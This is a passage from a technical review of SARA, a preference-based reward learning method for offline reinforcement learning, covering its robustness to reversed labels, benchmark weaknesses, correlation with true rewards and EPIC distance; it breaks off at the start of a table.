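The averaging argument assumes that the features don't depend on the labels, but SARA's encoder learns its features from those same labels, including the wrong ones. A kitchen segment contains 6,900 numbers (69 for each of 100 steps), while each kitchen dataset has fewer than 80 pairs with a clear preference. Among 1,000 independent features unrelated to quality, the largest gap between the two sets will usually exceed three standard errors by chance. In the example above, the useful feature has a gap of only 2.1 standard errors at a 20% error rate, so a training method that maximises separation could easily choose an irrelevant one instead.

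Training on groups may reduce this risk. Rajaram and colleagues divide each set into just two groups and shuffle their members every epoch. On hopper medium-replay, each group has about 345 segments, so a moderately useful feature is enough to separate them. Once the groups are well apart, the loss is low, and memorising individual wrong labels would reduce it little further. Rajaram and colleagues similarly suggest that shuffling forces the encoder to find patterns that hold across many different groups. But the encoder could still memorise wrong labels, since it trains for thousands of epochs on the same few hundred segments.

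SARA's default reward also uses only the preferred latent, whereas the averaging argument concerns the difference between two averages. Suppose $z_p^*$ were a simple average of latents, with all the truly better segments at one point and all the truly worse ones at another. If the two points are opposites, wrong labels shorten the average without changing its direction, and the rewards stay the same because the cosine doesn't depend on length.

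If the two points are at right angles instead, 20% errors turn the average by 14 degrees and 40% errors turn it by 34 degrees. A good segment gets a reward of 1 without errors, 0.97 with 20% errors and 0.83 with 40%, while a bad segment's reward rises from 0 to 0.24 and then to 0.55. SARA's resistance to wrong labels therefore depends partly on how nearly opposite the two reference latents are.

### SARA's results with reversed labels

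Rajaram and colleagues tested all four methods on six tasks, with 0%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the non-neutral labels reversed and eight random seeds for each setting. They put the two pen tasks in an appendix because scores on those tasks varied widely between episodes and mostly differed little between methods. The table shows how the average scores changed between 0% and 20% reversed labels.

| Dataset | PT | PT+ADT | DPPO | SARA |
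|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | 74.5 → 49.8 | 80.2 → 62.9 | 69.0 → 68.7 | 84.7 → 82.9 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 89.6 → 68.1 | 71.3 → 79.0 | 108.1 → 28.9 | 80.5 → 85.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 74.4 → 71.7 | 75.7 → 74.4 | 47.2 → 41.0 | 78.2 → 76.3 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 109.7 → 109.4 | 110.0 → 109.5 | 108.7 → 108.8 | 108.4 → 108.4 |
| Kitchen partial | 59.5 → 58.6 | 61.7 → 60.6 | 40.4 → 38.4 | 64.8 → 64.2 |
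| Kitchen mixed | 53.3 → 44.7 | 53.5 → 41.6 | 43.6 → 46.1 | 50.5 → 49.0 |
| Average | 76.8 → 67.0 | 75.4 → 71.3 | 69.5 → 55.3 | 77.8 → 77.7 |

SARA's average score hardly changed, while every baseline's fell. With the original labels, SARA was only one point ahead of PT, so its lead at a 20% error rate comes almost entirely from its smaller drop. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that classifiers overtake Bradley-Terry models as the error rate rises.

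DPPO's score on hopper medium-expert fell from 108.09 to 28.92, which accounts for over 90% of its total decline. That dataset has 100 pairs, 28 of them ties, so reversing 20% of the rest changes about 14 labels. The same error rate had no effect on DPPO's score on walker2d medium-expert, so the hopper result shows that a few wrong labels can ruin DPPO's policy, but not that they usually do. If all eight seeds used the same reversed labels, the variation between seeds also understates the uncertainty, because it leaves out how much the score depends on which labels were reversed.

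Rajaram and colleagues report that SARA improved on the baselines by an average of 31% at the 20% error rate. This figure is the average of 18 ratios, one for each combination of task and baseline. SARA scored nearly three times as much as DPPO on hopper medium-expert, and that one ratio contributes 11 of the 31 percentage points. The average improvement over PT+ADT, the strongest baseline at this error rate, is 11%.

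With 40% of labels wrong, SARA did worse than a baseline on both kitchen tasks. This is unsurprising given the averaging argument, since each kitchen dataset has fewer than 80 clear labels and a 40% error rate leaves only a fifth of the original gap. Hopper medium-replay has 310 clear labels, so its signal should be more usable at the same error rate.

Rajaram and colleagues compare the methods overall with a Wilcoxon test on 24 cells, one for each task at each error rate. The test ranks the differences between two methods by size and checks whether the ranks favour one method by more than chance would explain. It assumes that the cells are independent, but every task appears four times, with the same recordings and mostly the same labels. A method that suits hopper medium-replay will tend to do better in all four of that task's cells, so the test makes the evidence look stronger than it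 is.

Treating the six tasks as the independent units gives weaker evidence. At 20%, SARA beats each baseline on five tasks and loses on walker2d medium-expert, by a smaller margin than any of its wins. The same test on these six differences gives a two-sided p-value of 0.06 against every baseline. Even a win on all six would give 0.03, so six tasks can't provide very strong evidence. The results still make it fairly likely that SARA withstands random reversals better than these three methods on similar tasks.

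A stable score doesn't necessarily mean a good reward, because a reward that ignored the labels would be just as stable. Reversing 50% of the labels would be a useful check, since it removes all information about which segments people preferred. If SARA still scored about 78, its stable score with 20% of the labels reversed would be little evidence that its rewards are good.

### Ties and scripted labels

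The first version of the SARA paper also tests label changes that don't involve errors. In one variant, Rajaram and colleagues removed the ties, which make up 22% to 38% of the pairs in the six datasets. In another, they replaced the human labels with labels generated by a script. The table shows the averages over the same six tasks.

| Labels | PT | PT+ADT | DPPO | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, with ties | 76.8 | 75.4 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
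| Human, without ties | 74.0 | 76.1 | 70.1 | 78.0 |
| Human, 20% reversed | 67.0 | 71.3 | 55.3 | 77.7 |
| Scripted | 67.3 | 75.9 | 63.2 | 79.2 |

The averaging argument also explains why ties should matter little to SARA. Both segments of a tied pair go into both sets, so they add the same amount to each and cancel out of the difference. On hopper medium-replay, the 310 clear pairs and 190 ties put 690 segments in each set, and 380 of these appear in both. Ties shrink the gap between the two averages to 45% of what it would be without them, a larger reduction than 20% errors would cause. But they shrink the random variation in the gap by the same factor, so the gap stays the same number of standard errors wide.

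In a Bradley-Terry model, by contrast, each tie pulls the two segments' total rewards together. When the ties were removed, PT's score rose by 12 points on hopper medium-replay but fell by 30 on hopper medium-expert, where its standard deviations were 28 and 46 points.

The scripted labels always agree with the environment reward, so they contain no errors by the standard used for the final scores. Yet on hopper medium-replay, PT scored 38.4 with them, compared with 49.8 when 20% of the human labels were reversed and 74.5 with the original human labels. DPPO's score also fell, from 69.0 with the original human labels to 32.8 with the scripted ones. PT and DPPO are therefore sensitive to label changes in general, and some of their decline when 20% of the labels are reversed may have little to do with the labels being wrong.

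SARA's scores changed less on average, but they still changed a lot on some datasets. On kitchen partial, scripted labels lowered SARA's score from 64.8 to 56.1 and raised PT's from 59.5 to 68.3. On hopper medium-expert, they raised SARA's score by 16 points.

### What the plot of latents shows

Rajaram and colleagues offer their plot of the hopper medium-replay latents as an explanation of SARA's robustness. The plot uses t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that near neighbours stay close together. When they coloured the points by true reward, the segments far from both reference latents had low rewards, even though people had labelled some of them as preferred. They conclude that the encoder doesn't place poor segments in the preferred cluster just because of their labels.

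Poor segments far from $z_p^*$ would then earn low similarity rewards despite their labels. Researchers could also remove these segments before training a policy by imitation, although Rajaram and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

The plot is weaker evidence about wrong labels, because its labels were the original human ones with the ties removed. A preferred segment with a low true reward may have been labelled correctly, since it may have been compared with an even worse one. The same pattern would also have to appear in the 16-dimensional latents, because t-SNE doesn't reliably preserve long distances. A direct test would be to reverse 20% of the labels, train the encoder, and check whether the latents of the reversed segments lie with the set they were moved to or the set they came from.

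### Filtering out wrong labels

Another approach is to find the wrong labels and ignore them. RIME, by Cheng and colleagues (2024), compares each label with the reward model's prediction and rejects the label if the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them exceeds a threshold that changes during training. For a clear label, this divergence equals the Bradley-Terry loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. At a gap of 3, a right label has a loss of 0.05 and a wrong one a loss of 3.05, so they are easy to tell apart. RIME collects new preferences while the policy trains, and Rajaram and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it would be hard to adapt to a fixed set of labels.

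They instead used adaptive denoising, the filter in PT+ADT, which relies on the same loss. The share of pairs it discards rises by 0.3 percentage points per training step, up to a limit of 30% after 100 steps. Starting slowly gives the model time to learn the general pattern before the filter relies on the model's predictions.

The 30% limit doesn't adjust to the number of errors. With 20% of the clear labels reversed on hopper medium-replay, 62 of the 500 pairs are wrong, but the limit is 150 pairs, and removing that many discards at least 88 that are correct or tied. The filter is especially likely to remove ties, because their loss can't fall below 0.69, while a well-fitted clear pair has a loss near zero. At a 40% error rate on a dataset with few ties, the filter can't remove all the errors.

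With 20% of the labels wrong, the filter raised PT's average score from 67.0 to 71.3, mostly through gains on the two hopper datasets, but lowered its score on kitchen mixed from 44.7 to 41.6. With the original labels, the filter lowered the average by 1.4 points.

PEARL keeps every label but estimates the uncertainty in each reward. It transfers preferences from one robot task to another by matching their trajectories, which inevitably produces some wrong labels. Its reward model outputs a mean and a variance, so each reward is a Gaussian distribution instead of a single number. The model can then account for conflicting labels by raising the variance or changing the mean.

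### Errors that depend on the segments

A filter works best when wrong labels are spread at random, because many then fall on pairs that the model can easily judge. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested labelling errors whose probability depended on the trajectories' features, their similarity or the margin between them. They also used a language model as the labeller and found that its errors had similar characteristics.

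A leading noise-robust method performed significantly worse in some of these settings, and a method with no protection against noise outperformed it in most settings. Success against random reversals is therefore poor evidence that a method can handle the mistakes people actually make.

A filter that removes the labels with the largest losses will miss many of the errors on close pairs. If the model puts a gap of 0.2 between two segments, a correct label has a loss of 0.60 and a wrong one a loss of 0.80. Both are small compared with the loss for a wrong label on an easy pair. The filter will also discard correct labels that contradict the model's prediction.

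Averages should be less affected when the wrong labels fall on pairs of nearly identical segments, because swapping two such segments barely changes either set. Suppose half the pairs differ by one standard deviation and the other half don't differ at all, so that the average gap is 0.5. If 20% of all labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, the gap falls to 0.3. If the errors all fall on the pairs that don't differ, it stays at 0.5. Errors that consistently favour some feature are more dangerous, because they can change the gap's direction. Rajaram and colleagues reversed labels only at random, so their results don't cover errors concentrated on similar pairs or errors that favour a feature.

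## What returns on standard benchmarks can show

SARA's steady returns under wrong labels are evidence of a good reward only if a bad reward would have lowered them. It may not have, because in offline learning the algorithm keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. If most of that behaviour is good, the policy can score well with almost any reward.

### Training without a reward

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested how much the reward matters on 17 D4RL datasets by replacing every recorded reward with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and training policies on the result. Their main results use Advantage Weighted Regression (AWR), which, like IQL, imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to better ones. If every reward is zero, no action counts as better than another, so AWR imitates them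 all equally. The same should happen in IQL, where $Q$ and $V$ both settle at zero.

| Dataset | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | 1045.6 | 1127.4 | 954.6 | 18.3 | 0% |
| Hopper medium-expert | 623.0 | 615.8 | 587.3 | 18.3 | 1.2% |
| Halfcheetah medium | 4096.0 | 3984.4 | 3898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| Halfcheetah random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
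| Flow-merge random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 57.7% |
| Maze2d medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |
| Maze2d umaze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87.3% |

These are raw returns, not normalised scores. The "random" column probably gives the return of a policy that acts at random, since it is the same for every dataset with the same robot. The loss is how much higher the return is with the true reward than with the best of the three alternatives, divided by how much higher it is than with the worst.

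Shin and colleagues judged a dataset suitable for testing learned rewards if the loss was about 20% or more. Five datasets qualified: the two mazes, a traffic-merging task, halfcheetah random and kitchen complete. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary. An earlier workshop version, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), set it at 25%, and halfcheetah random would fall short of that on the later version's figures.

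None of the tasks in SARA's main comparison qualified. Both hopper datasets and both kitchen datasets fell below the threshold, and Shin and colleagues did not test walker2d. But the kitchen evidence is weak because the table gives those returns to only one decimal place. The table lists a loss of 16.7% for kitchen mixed, but the average reward scored 0.5 there and the true reward scored 0.3, which should make the loss zero.

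AWR also made poor use of the true reward. On hopper medium-expert, where half the data comes from an expert, its return was 623, compared with 1152 on the medium dataset, which has no expert data. An algorithm that learns so little from a good reward will produce similar returns from good and bad rewards, though a stronger algorithm might separate them better.

Shin and colleagues also compared five ways of choosing which pairs to label, scoring the policies so that 100 matched the result of training with the true reward. The five scores ranged from 44 to 86 on maze2d medium, but only from 95 to 104 on hopper medium-replay. Someone who tested only on hopper would have concluded that how the pairs were chosen hardly mattered.

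*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found a similar pattern. Its reward models differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences, but across 12 D4RL tasks they led to policies with similar returns. The paper attributes this to a known weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. Datasets on which returns depend little on the reward could produce the same result.

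### Why caution can stand in for a reward

Imitation explains why a policy trained without a useful reward can match the recorded behaviour, but not why it would do better. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found policies that did much better. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, using the true reward and three wrong ones: zero everywhere, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true reward multiplied by −1.

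Their explanation combines a property of the algorithms with a property of the data. Cautious offline algorithms assume that unrecorded behaviour will turn out badly. Let $c(s,a)$ be 1 if a state-action pair is absent from the data and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently cautious algorithm, trained on any reward $\tilde r$, approximately solves

$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^\pi \le 0,$$

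where $V^\pi$ is the expected discounted sum under policy $\pi$. The policy has to remain within the recorded behaviour for the whole episode, and the reward only decides between the policies that manage this. If all of those are good, even a wrong reward leads to a good policy.

Hopper data often has this property. The episode ends when the robot falls, so a policy that stays within the data for a long time has to keep the robot upright. In most of the hopper and walker2d datasets, longer episodes also have higher returns. Halfcheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so their length is unrelated to their quality, and the wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation on that task.

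The table shows normalised scores for two of the algorithms. ATAC is designed to be cautious and underestimates the value of behaviour that the data doesn't support. IQL is cautious only in that it avoids evaluating actions that aren't in the data.

| Dataset and algorithm | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium, ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
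| Hopper medium, IQL | 57.4 | 43.0 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| Hopper medium-replay, ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Hopper medium-replay, IQL | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

On hopper medium, plain imitation scored 53.3. ATAC scored over 90 with each wrong reward, even the one that penalised moving forward and staying up. IQL stayed within ten points of imitation whenever the falls were left in or the reward was wrong.

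The behaviour in Hopper medium-replay is more varied, so a policy can stay within the data and perform well or badly, and the reward has more effect on which happens. ATAC still beat imitation (26.7) with all three wrong rewards, but scored well below its result with the true one.

IQL's low scores on this dataset don't establish that it needs a good reward, because the wrong-reward runs also used different data. For those runs, Li and colleagues removed the steps on which the robot fell, so that falling would count as leaving the data. Removing those steps while keeping the true reward cut IQL's score from 61.0 to 6.1. The experiment therefore doesn't show how IQL would do with a wrong reward on the complete dataset, which SARA's policies learned from.

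Li and colleagues used true returns to choose each agent's settings, so the true reward also had some indirect influence on the agents trained with wrong rewards. This makes those agents' high scores slightly less surprising, although the researchers chose from at most four combinations of settings for each algorithm.

### A constant reward on hopper

When the falls stay in the data, the reward's sign provides another incentive to stay upright. Suppose every step has a reward of 0.5. An episode of 1,000 steps earns 500 in total, while one that ends in a fall after 100 steps earns 50. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the value of having $n$ steps left is

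$$0.5\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} = 50\,(1 - 0.99^n).$$

With a constant reward of 0.5 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted return is 50.0 for an episode of 1,000 steps, 31.7 for 100 and 4.8 for 10. Because a fall ends the episode, IQL learns that actions leading to a fall are bad, although the reward contains no information about anyone's preferences. With a constant reward of −0.5, the returns become negative, and falling as soon as possible gives the highest return.

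The results of Shin and colleagues fit this example. The hopper's true reward includes a bonus of 1 for every step it stays up, so the average reward should be positive. Replacing every reward with this average worked better than replacing it with zero on all five hopper datasets, and better than using the true reward on four. On halfcheetah, where episodes never end early, the average worked better than zero on only three of five datasets.

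SARA's cosine reward can be positive or negative. If it is mostly positive on hopper and walker2d, some of SARA's return comes from the incentive to stay upright that any positive reward creates, and would remain if every reward were replaced by the average. If poor behaviour has a negative similarity, the reward will sometimes favour ending a bad episode early. Rajaram and colleagues don't report how often each case occurs. The labellers also wanted the agent to stay upright, so a reward that encourages this isn't entirely wrong, but SARA would not need a preferred latent to encourage it.

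### Learned rewards that beat the true reward

Rajaram and colleagues also trained IQL on the true environment reward. This baseline averaged 76.2 over the six main tasks, slightly less than SARA or PT with the original labels. The largest difference was on kitchen partial, where SARA scored 64.84 and the baseline scored 44.88. On that dataset, all three methods that learn a reward still scored higher than the baseline when 40% of the clear labels were wrong.

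A policy that fully maximises the true reward has the highest possible expected return, so training on a learned reward can only score higher because IQL fails to find that policy. The kitchen reward may be hard to learn from because it depends on completed goals, while a similarity reward can also change as the arm moves towards a goal. Chance may contribute too, since the true-reward score has a standard deviation of 31.4.

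A score above the true-reward baseline shows that IQL learned more from one set of rewards than from another, not that the learned reward describes the task better. *PrefMoE* (2026) goes further and suggests that such models may capture aspects of behaviour that hand-written rewards miss, after two learned rewards beat the true one on walker2d medium-expert. This dataset is poor evidence for that. In the experiments of Rajaram and colleagues, all four preference methods scored between 108.3 and 110.0 on it at every error rate up to 20%, while the true reward scored 107.6. Li and colleagues found that plain imitation kept the walker up for an average of 977 steps out of 1,000.

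The baseline score also varies between papers. On hopper medium-replay, Li and colleagues obtained 61.0 for IQL with the true reward, while Rajaram and colleagues obtained 92.3. The two groups used different implementations and different rules for reporting a score.

### The reporting rule and AntMaze

Li and colleagues evaluated the policy at the end of training. Rajaram and colleagues instead ran ten test episodes after every five epochs and kept a running average over the last eight tests, or 80 episodes. They averaged the resulting curves over the eight seeds and reported the highest point. They took this rule from Hejna and colleagues and applied it to every method, including the true-reward baseline.

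Averaging across seeds before taking the maximum over tests avoids one source of inflation. If two seeds score 90 and 50 at one test and 50 and 90 at the next, the average of their separate maxima is 90, while the maximum of their average is 70. But the rule still favours methods with unstable training. A policy that reaches 80 and then collapses to 50 scores higher than one that stays at 75. Someone with only recorded data couldn't choose the best moment to stop, because finding it requires running the policy and measuring its true return.

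The reported standard deviations are also hard to use for comparing methods, because they combine variation between episodes with variation between seeds. SARA's score on hopper medium-expert is 80.45 with a standard deviation of 48.1. If all of that variation came from episodes, the standard error of the average would be about 1.9 points. If it all came from seeds, the standard error would be 17 points. A ten-point difference between methods would be convincing in the first case but could easily be due to chance in the second.

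AntMaze would have added a task in which the robot has to reach a goal, not just stay upright, but Rajaram and colleagues left it out because of its goal-setting bug. As An and colleagues point out, the recordings favour sweeping through all the possible goals, while the simulator favours heading straight for one. A reward that correctly describes the recorded task can therefore get a low score. Even with the bug fixed, according to Rajaram and colleagues, leading offline algorithms score below 12 with the true reward, which leaves little room to distinguish good rewards from bad ones.

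### Controls for similarity rewards

Li and colleagues recommend training every offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one. For SARA, this would mean changing the similarity rewards after computing them and rerunning IQL with the same data, settings and scale factor. The falls should stay in the data, because removing them can by itself ruin IQL's policy.

| Control | What stays the same | What changes |
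|---|---|---|
| Give every step the average similarity reward | The average incentive to continue or end an episode | All steps become equally good |
| Shuffle the rewards among all the steps | The average and spread of the rewards | Rewards no longer depend on behaviour |
| Negate every reward | The size of the differences between steps | Good steps become bad, and the incentive to continue is reversed |

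If the constant reward scored 75 on walker2d medium-replay, SARA's measure of similarity would explain little of its 78.2, but if the constant scored 30, the similarity reward would clearly matter. The negated control is harder to interpret because it changes the average reward as well as reversing the order of the steps. Reflecting each reward around the average $m$, so that $r$ becomes $2m - r$, would reverse the order without changing the average. With an average of 0.5, a reward of 0.8 would become 0.2 instead of −0.8.

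Rajaram and colleagues ran none of these controls. They tried four combinations of the preferred and non-preferred similarities on hopper medium-replay, including one that used only the non-preferred latent. All four scored between 83.9 and 84.7. This could mean that the two latents are nearly opposite, or that IQL would do about as well with many different rewards. Testing a constant reward would help tell these explanations apart.

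Other results suggest that the reward does matter on this dataset. Rajaram and colleagues replaced SARA's set encoding with contrastive learning on individual segments, followed by a Bradley-Terry reward model. With 20% of the labels wrong, this change lowered the score from 82.9 to 64.2. A poor enough reward can therefore hurt the policy, but a constant reward might do less harm. For optimal transport rewards, Luo and colleagues report imitation scores that serve as a partial control. Zero rewards should produce much the same policy as imitation, but imitation leaves out the incentive to stay upright.

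### Datasets that need a good reward

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) introduced new datasets because policies can score well on D4RL by being cautious, without accurate preference learning. The datasets cover MetaWorld and the DeepMind Control Suite, and existing preference methods failed on many of the tasks even with large numbers of labels. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopted the MetaWorld datasets because policies trained on them with random or constant rewards fail.

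Whether a benchmark can test a reward depends on how researchers collected the data and when they ended the episodes, as well as on the tasks. Li and colleagues also used MetaWorld, but with recordings from scripted policies and episodes that ended on success. In that setup, agents trained with wrong rewards often did about as well as those trained by imitation, and sometimes better.

Another solution is to train policies for different behaviours on the same recordings. Shin and colleagues recorded random movements of a cart with a pole attached, in episodes that always lasted 200 steps. A policy trained on preferences for swinging the pole clockwise did so for 128 steps on average, compared with 71 in the data. Preferences for swinging it counterclockwise raised the average from 72 steps to 190. Caution and episode length can't explain both results, because only the preferences differed.

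SARA's Reacher experiment has a similar advantage, because adding the similarity reward reversed the arm's direction, and the agent learned online, without the conservatism of an offline algorithm. Repeating the experiment offline, with preferences for each direction, would test the similarity reward more directly than another high score on hopper.

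## How closely the similarity reward tracks the true reward

A policy's return depends on the data and the learning algorithm as well as the reward. A more direct test is to compare the learned reward with the true one, step by step. Rajaram and colleagues do this by computing the Pearson correlation between the two over all the recorded steps in each dataset. If $\hat r_t$ is the inferred reward at a step, $r_t$ is the environment reward and a bar marks an average,

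$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (\hat r_t - \bar{\hat r})(r_t - \bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat r_t - \bar{\hat r})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (r_t - \bar r)^2}}.$$

A value of 1 means that the two rewards rise and fall together along a straight line. A value of 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship, and −1 means that one falls along a straight line as the other rises.

The labellers never saw the environment reward, so correlation with it measures how well the similarity reward agrees with the labellers only if they wanted the behaviour that the environment reward favours. Rajaram and colleagues argue that the labelling instructions match the environment reward closely enough, but according to a supplement to their paper, human labels and true rewards frequently disagree. On hopper, a reward that followed the instructions would give lower scores to fast steps with unsteady landings, but the environment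 reward scores some of these steps highly. A low correlation can therefore mean either that the method failed or that it learned something the environment reward leaves out.

The correlation also misses part of what determines a hopper's return. Almost every recorded step earns the same bonus for staying upright, and a constant term can't affect a correlation. The hopper correlation therefore mostly measures whether the learned reward tracks speed, and barely tests whether it can detect a coming fall.

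### SARA's correlations

Each cell lists the correlations, averaged over eight seeds, with 0%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the clear labels reversed. DPPO is missing because it doesn't produce rewards.

| Dataset | PT | PT+ADT | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | 0.04, 0.08, 0.03, −0.04 | 0.08, 0.06, 0.04, −0.03 | 0.39, 0.19, 0.36, 0.02 |
| Hopper medium-expert | −0.09, −0.01, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.14, 0.16, 0.02, 0.06 | 0.55, 0.28, 0.14, 0.13 |
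| Walker2d medium-replay | 0.34, 0.27, 0.19, 0.04 | 0.50, 0.36, 0.36, 0.12 | 0.73, 0.70, 0.56, 0.32 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 0.50, 0.33, 0.11, −0.14 | 0.73, 0.65, 0.48, −0.09 | 0.84, 0.86, 0.81, 0.51 |
| Kitchen partial | 0.22, 0.07, −0.10, −0.15 | 0.13, −0.01, −0.15, −0.18 | 0.39, 0.36, 0.30, 0.22 |
| Kitchen mixed | 0.01, −0.26, −0.26, −0.24 | −0.10, −0.34, −0.44, −0.49 | 0.06, −0.14, 0.03, 0.02 |
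| Average | 0.17, 0.08, 0.01, −0.08 | 0.25, 0.15, 0.05, −0.10 | 0.49, 0.38, 0.37, 0.20 |

SARA's reward has the highest average correlation with the true reward for every dataset at every error rate. On walker2d the correlation is strong and stays strong when many labels are wrong. On hopper it is weaker and more erratic, and on kitchen mixed it is close to zero even with the original labels.

Wrong labels affect SARA's rewards more than its returns suggest. When the share of wrong labels rose from 0% to 20%, SARA's average return barely changed, but the average correlation between its reward and the true reward fell by a quarter. On hopper medium-expert, the correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.14 while the return rose by about five points.

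The correlation also varies widely between seeds. On hopper medium-expert with 20% errors, SARA's correlation averages 0.14 over eight seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.55. Some of the eight correlations must be negative to produce that average and spread, so some of the encoders gave higher rewards to worse steps. Yet the policies trained on these rewards averaged 85.2, with a standard deviation of 17.0, SARA's smallest on this dataset.

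The high figures for walker2d medium-expert may partly reflect its equal mix of expert and partly trained behaviour. A reward of 1 for every expert step and 0 for every other step would not distinguish good expert steps from bad ones. It would still have a correlation of 0.71 with the true reward if the expert's true rewards averaged two standard deviations above the other policy's, with the same spread within each half. SARA's reward summarises the whole trajectory so far, so it is well suited to identifying which policy produced a recording.

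One way to check for this is to compute the correlation within each trajectory and then average the results. *LEMUR* (2026), which learns rewards from several teachers' preferences, reports both this average and the correlation over all steps. Rajaram and colleagues report only the latter.

### Low correlations with high returns

On hopper medium-expert, a higher correlation with the environment reward didn't guarantee a better policy. PT's rewards had a correlation of −0.09, but its policy scored 89.64. SARA's rewards had a correlation of 0.55, and its policy scored 80.45. The policy trained on the environment reward itself scored 80.82. These scores vary a lot between runs, so their order could be partly chance.

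In other cells too, a higher correlation with the true reward did not always come with a higher return. With 10% errors on hopper medium-replay, PT scored 86.3 with a correlation of 0.08, while SARA scored 83.7 with 0.19. On kitchen partial with 40% errors, PT+ADT had a correlation of −0.18 but scored 58.7, above the 44.9 scored with the true reward. Across all datasets and error rates, SARA had the higher correlation in all 48 comparisons with PT and PT+ADT, and the higher return in 34.

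Rajaram and colleagues suggest that PT did well on hopper medium-expert because Bradley-Terry rewards learned from expert-heavy data can be better for training than the environment reward. Another possible explanation is the caution built into offline RL algorithms, which can produce a good policy even from a bad reward.

A third possibility is that PT puts the right rewards on the wrong steps. For example, if the true rewards alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 and the learned rewards come one step late, as 0, 1, 0, 1, the correlation is −1, although both give the same total over any even number of steps. PT's training loss depends on the totals for 100-step segments, so it does little to determine where within a segment the reward falls. Such delays lower the per-step correlation, even though they may do little harm to the policy.

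### High correlations with bad policies

A reward can also correlate well with the true one and lead to a useless policy. Take 100 recorded steps:

| Steps | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The average true reward is 0.45 and the average learned reward is 0.525. The covariance is $0.45 - 0.45 \times 0.525 = 0.214$, and the standard deviations are 0.497 and 0.536, so

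$$\rho = \frac{0.214}{0.497 \times 0.536} = 0.80.$$

This correlation is close to SARA's best results. But a policy that can repeat any of these steps and seeks the highest learned reward will always choose one of the last five, which give no true reward. The correlation is high because those steps are rare in the recordings, and it doesn't measure how often a trained policy will choose them. A cosine can't be as high as the learned reward of 1.5, but multiplying all the learned rewards by 0.6 would bring them into range without changing the correlation.

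Comparing ranks instead of values doesn't help here. *LEMUR* uses Spearman correlation, which replaces each reward with its rank, on the grounds that preferences determine a reward only up to an increasing transformation. In this example the Spearman correlation is also 0.80.

Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the correlation unchanged. Suppose a good hopper earns 3 per step for 1,000 steps, while a poor one earns 1 per step and falls after 10. Their true totals are 3,000 and 10. Subtracting 4 from every reward keeps the correlation with the true reward at exactly 1, but the totals become −1,000 and −30, so the hopper that falls early now scores higher. It still does with a discount of 0.99 per step, which makes the totals about −100 and −29. When episodes vary in length, a correlation is therefore hard to interpret without the average learned reward.

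### EPIC distance

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a way to compare rewards that ignores some harmless differences between them. They wanted an alternative to judging a reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. That test makes a good reward look bad if the algorithm fails to optimise it, and it can miss flaws in a reward that don't affect behaviour in the test environment. For example, if a user prefers A to B to C and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent still goes to A. The mistake appears only when A is out of reach and the agent goes to C instead of B.

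EPIC ignores potential-based shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ can be any function that gives each state a score. In an endless discounted episode, these additions cancel from one step to the next and leave only $-\Phi(s_0)$. The policy has no control over its starting state, so shaping never changes which policy is best. EPIC removes it by converting each reward $R$ to a standard form:

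$$C_R(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\, m(s') - \gamma\,\bar m.$$

Here $m(s)$ is the average reward for taking a random action in state $s$ and landing in a random next state, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over random states. The two middle terms contain the same shaping with the opposite sign, so it cancels, and the last term removes any constant. The distance between two rewards then depends on the Pearson correlation between their standard forms:

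$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. *STARC* (2023) describes it equivalently as half the Euclidean distance between the two standard forms after each is scaled to length 1. The distance can also be 0 in the alternating example above, where the plain correlation was −1. This happens if the state records whether the previous step earned a reward, because giving the reward one step late is then a combination of shaping and rescaling.

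Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where a point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. They measured how far several rewards were from the true one, using steps from a random policy, an expert or a mixture of the two, and then trained policies on each reward. Training on the true reward gave a return of −5.2.

| Reward | Distance, random steps | Distance, expert steps | Distance, mixture | Return after training |
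|---|---|---|---|---|
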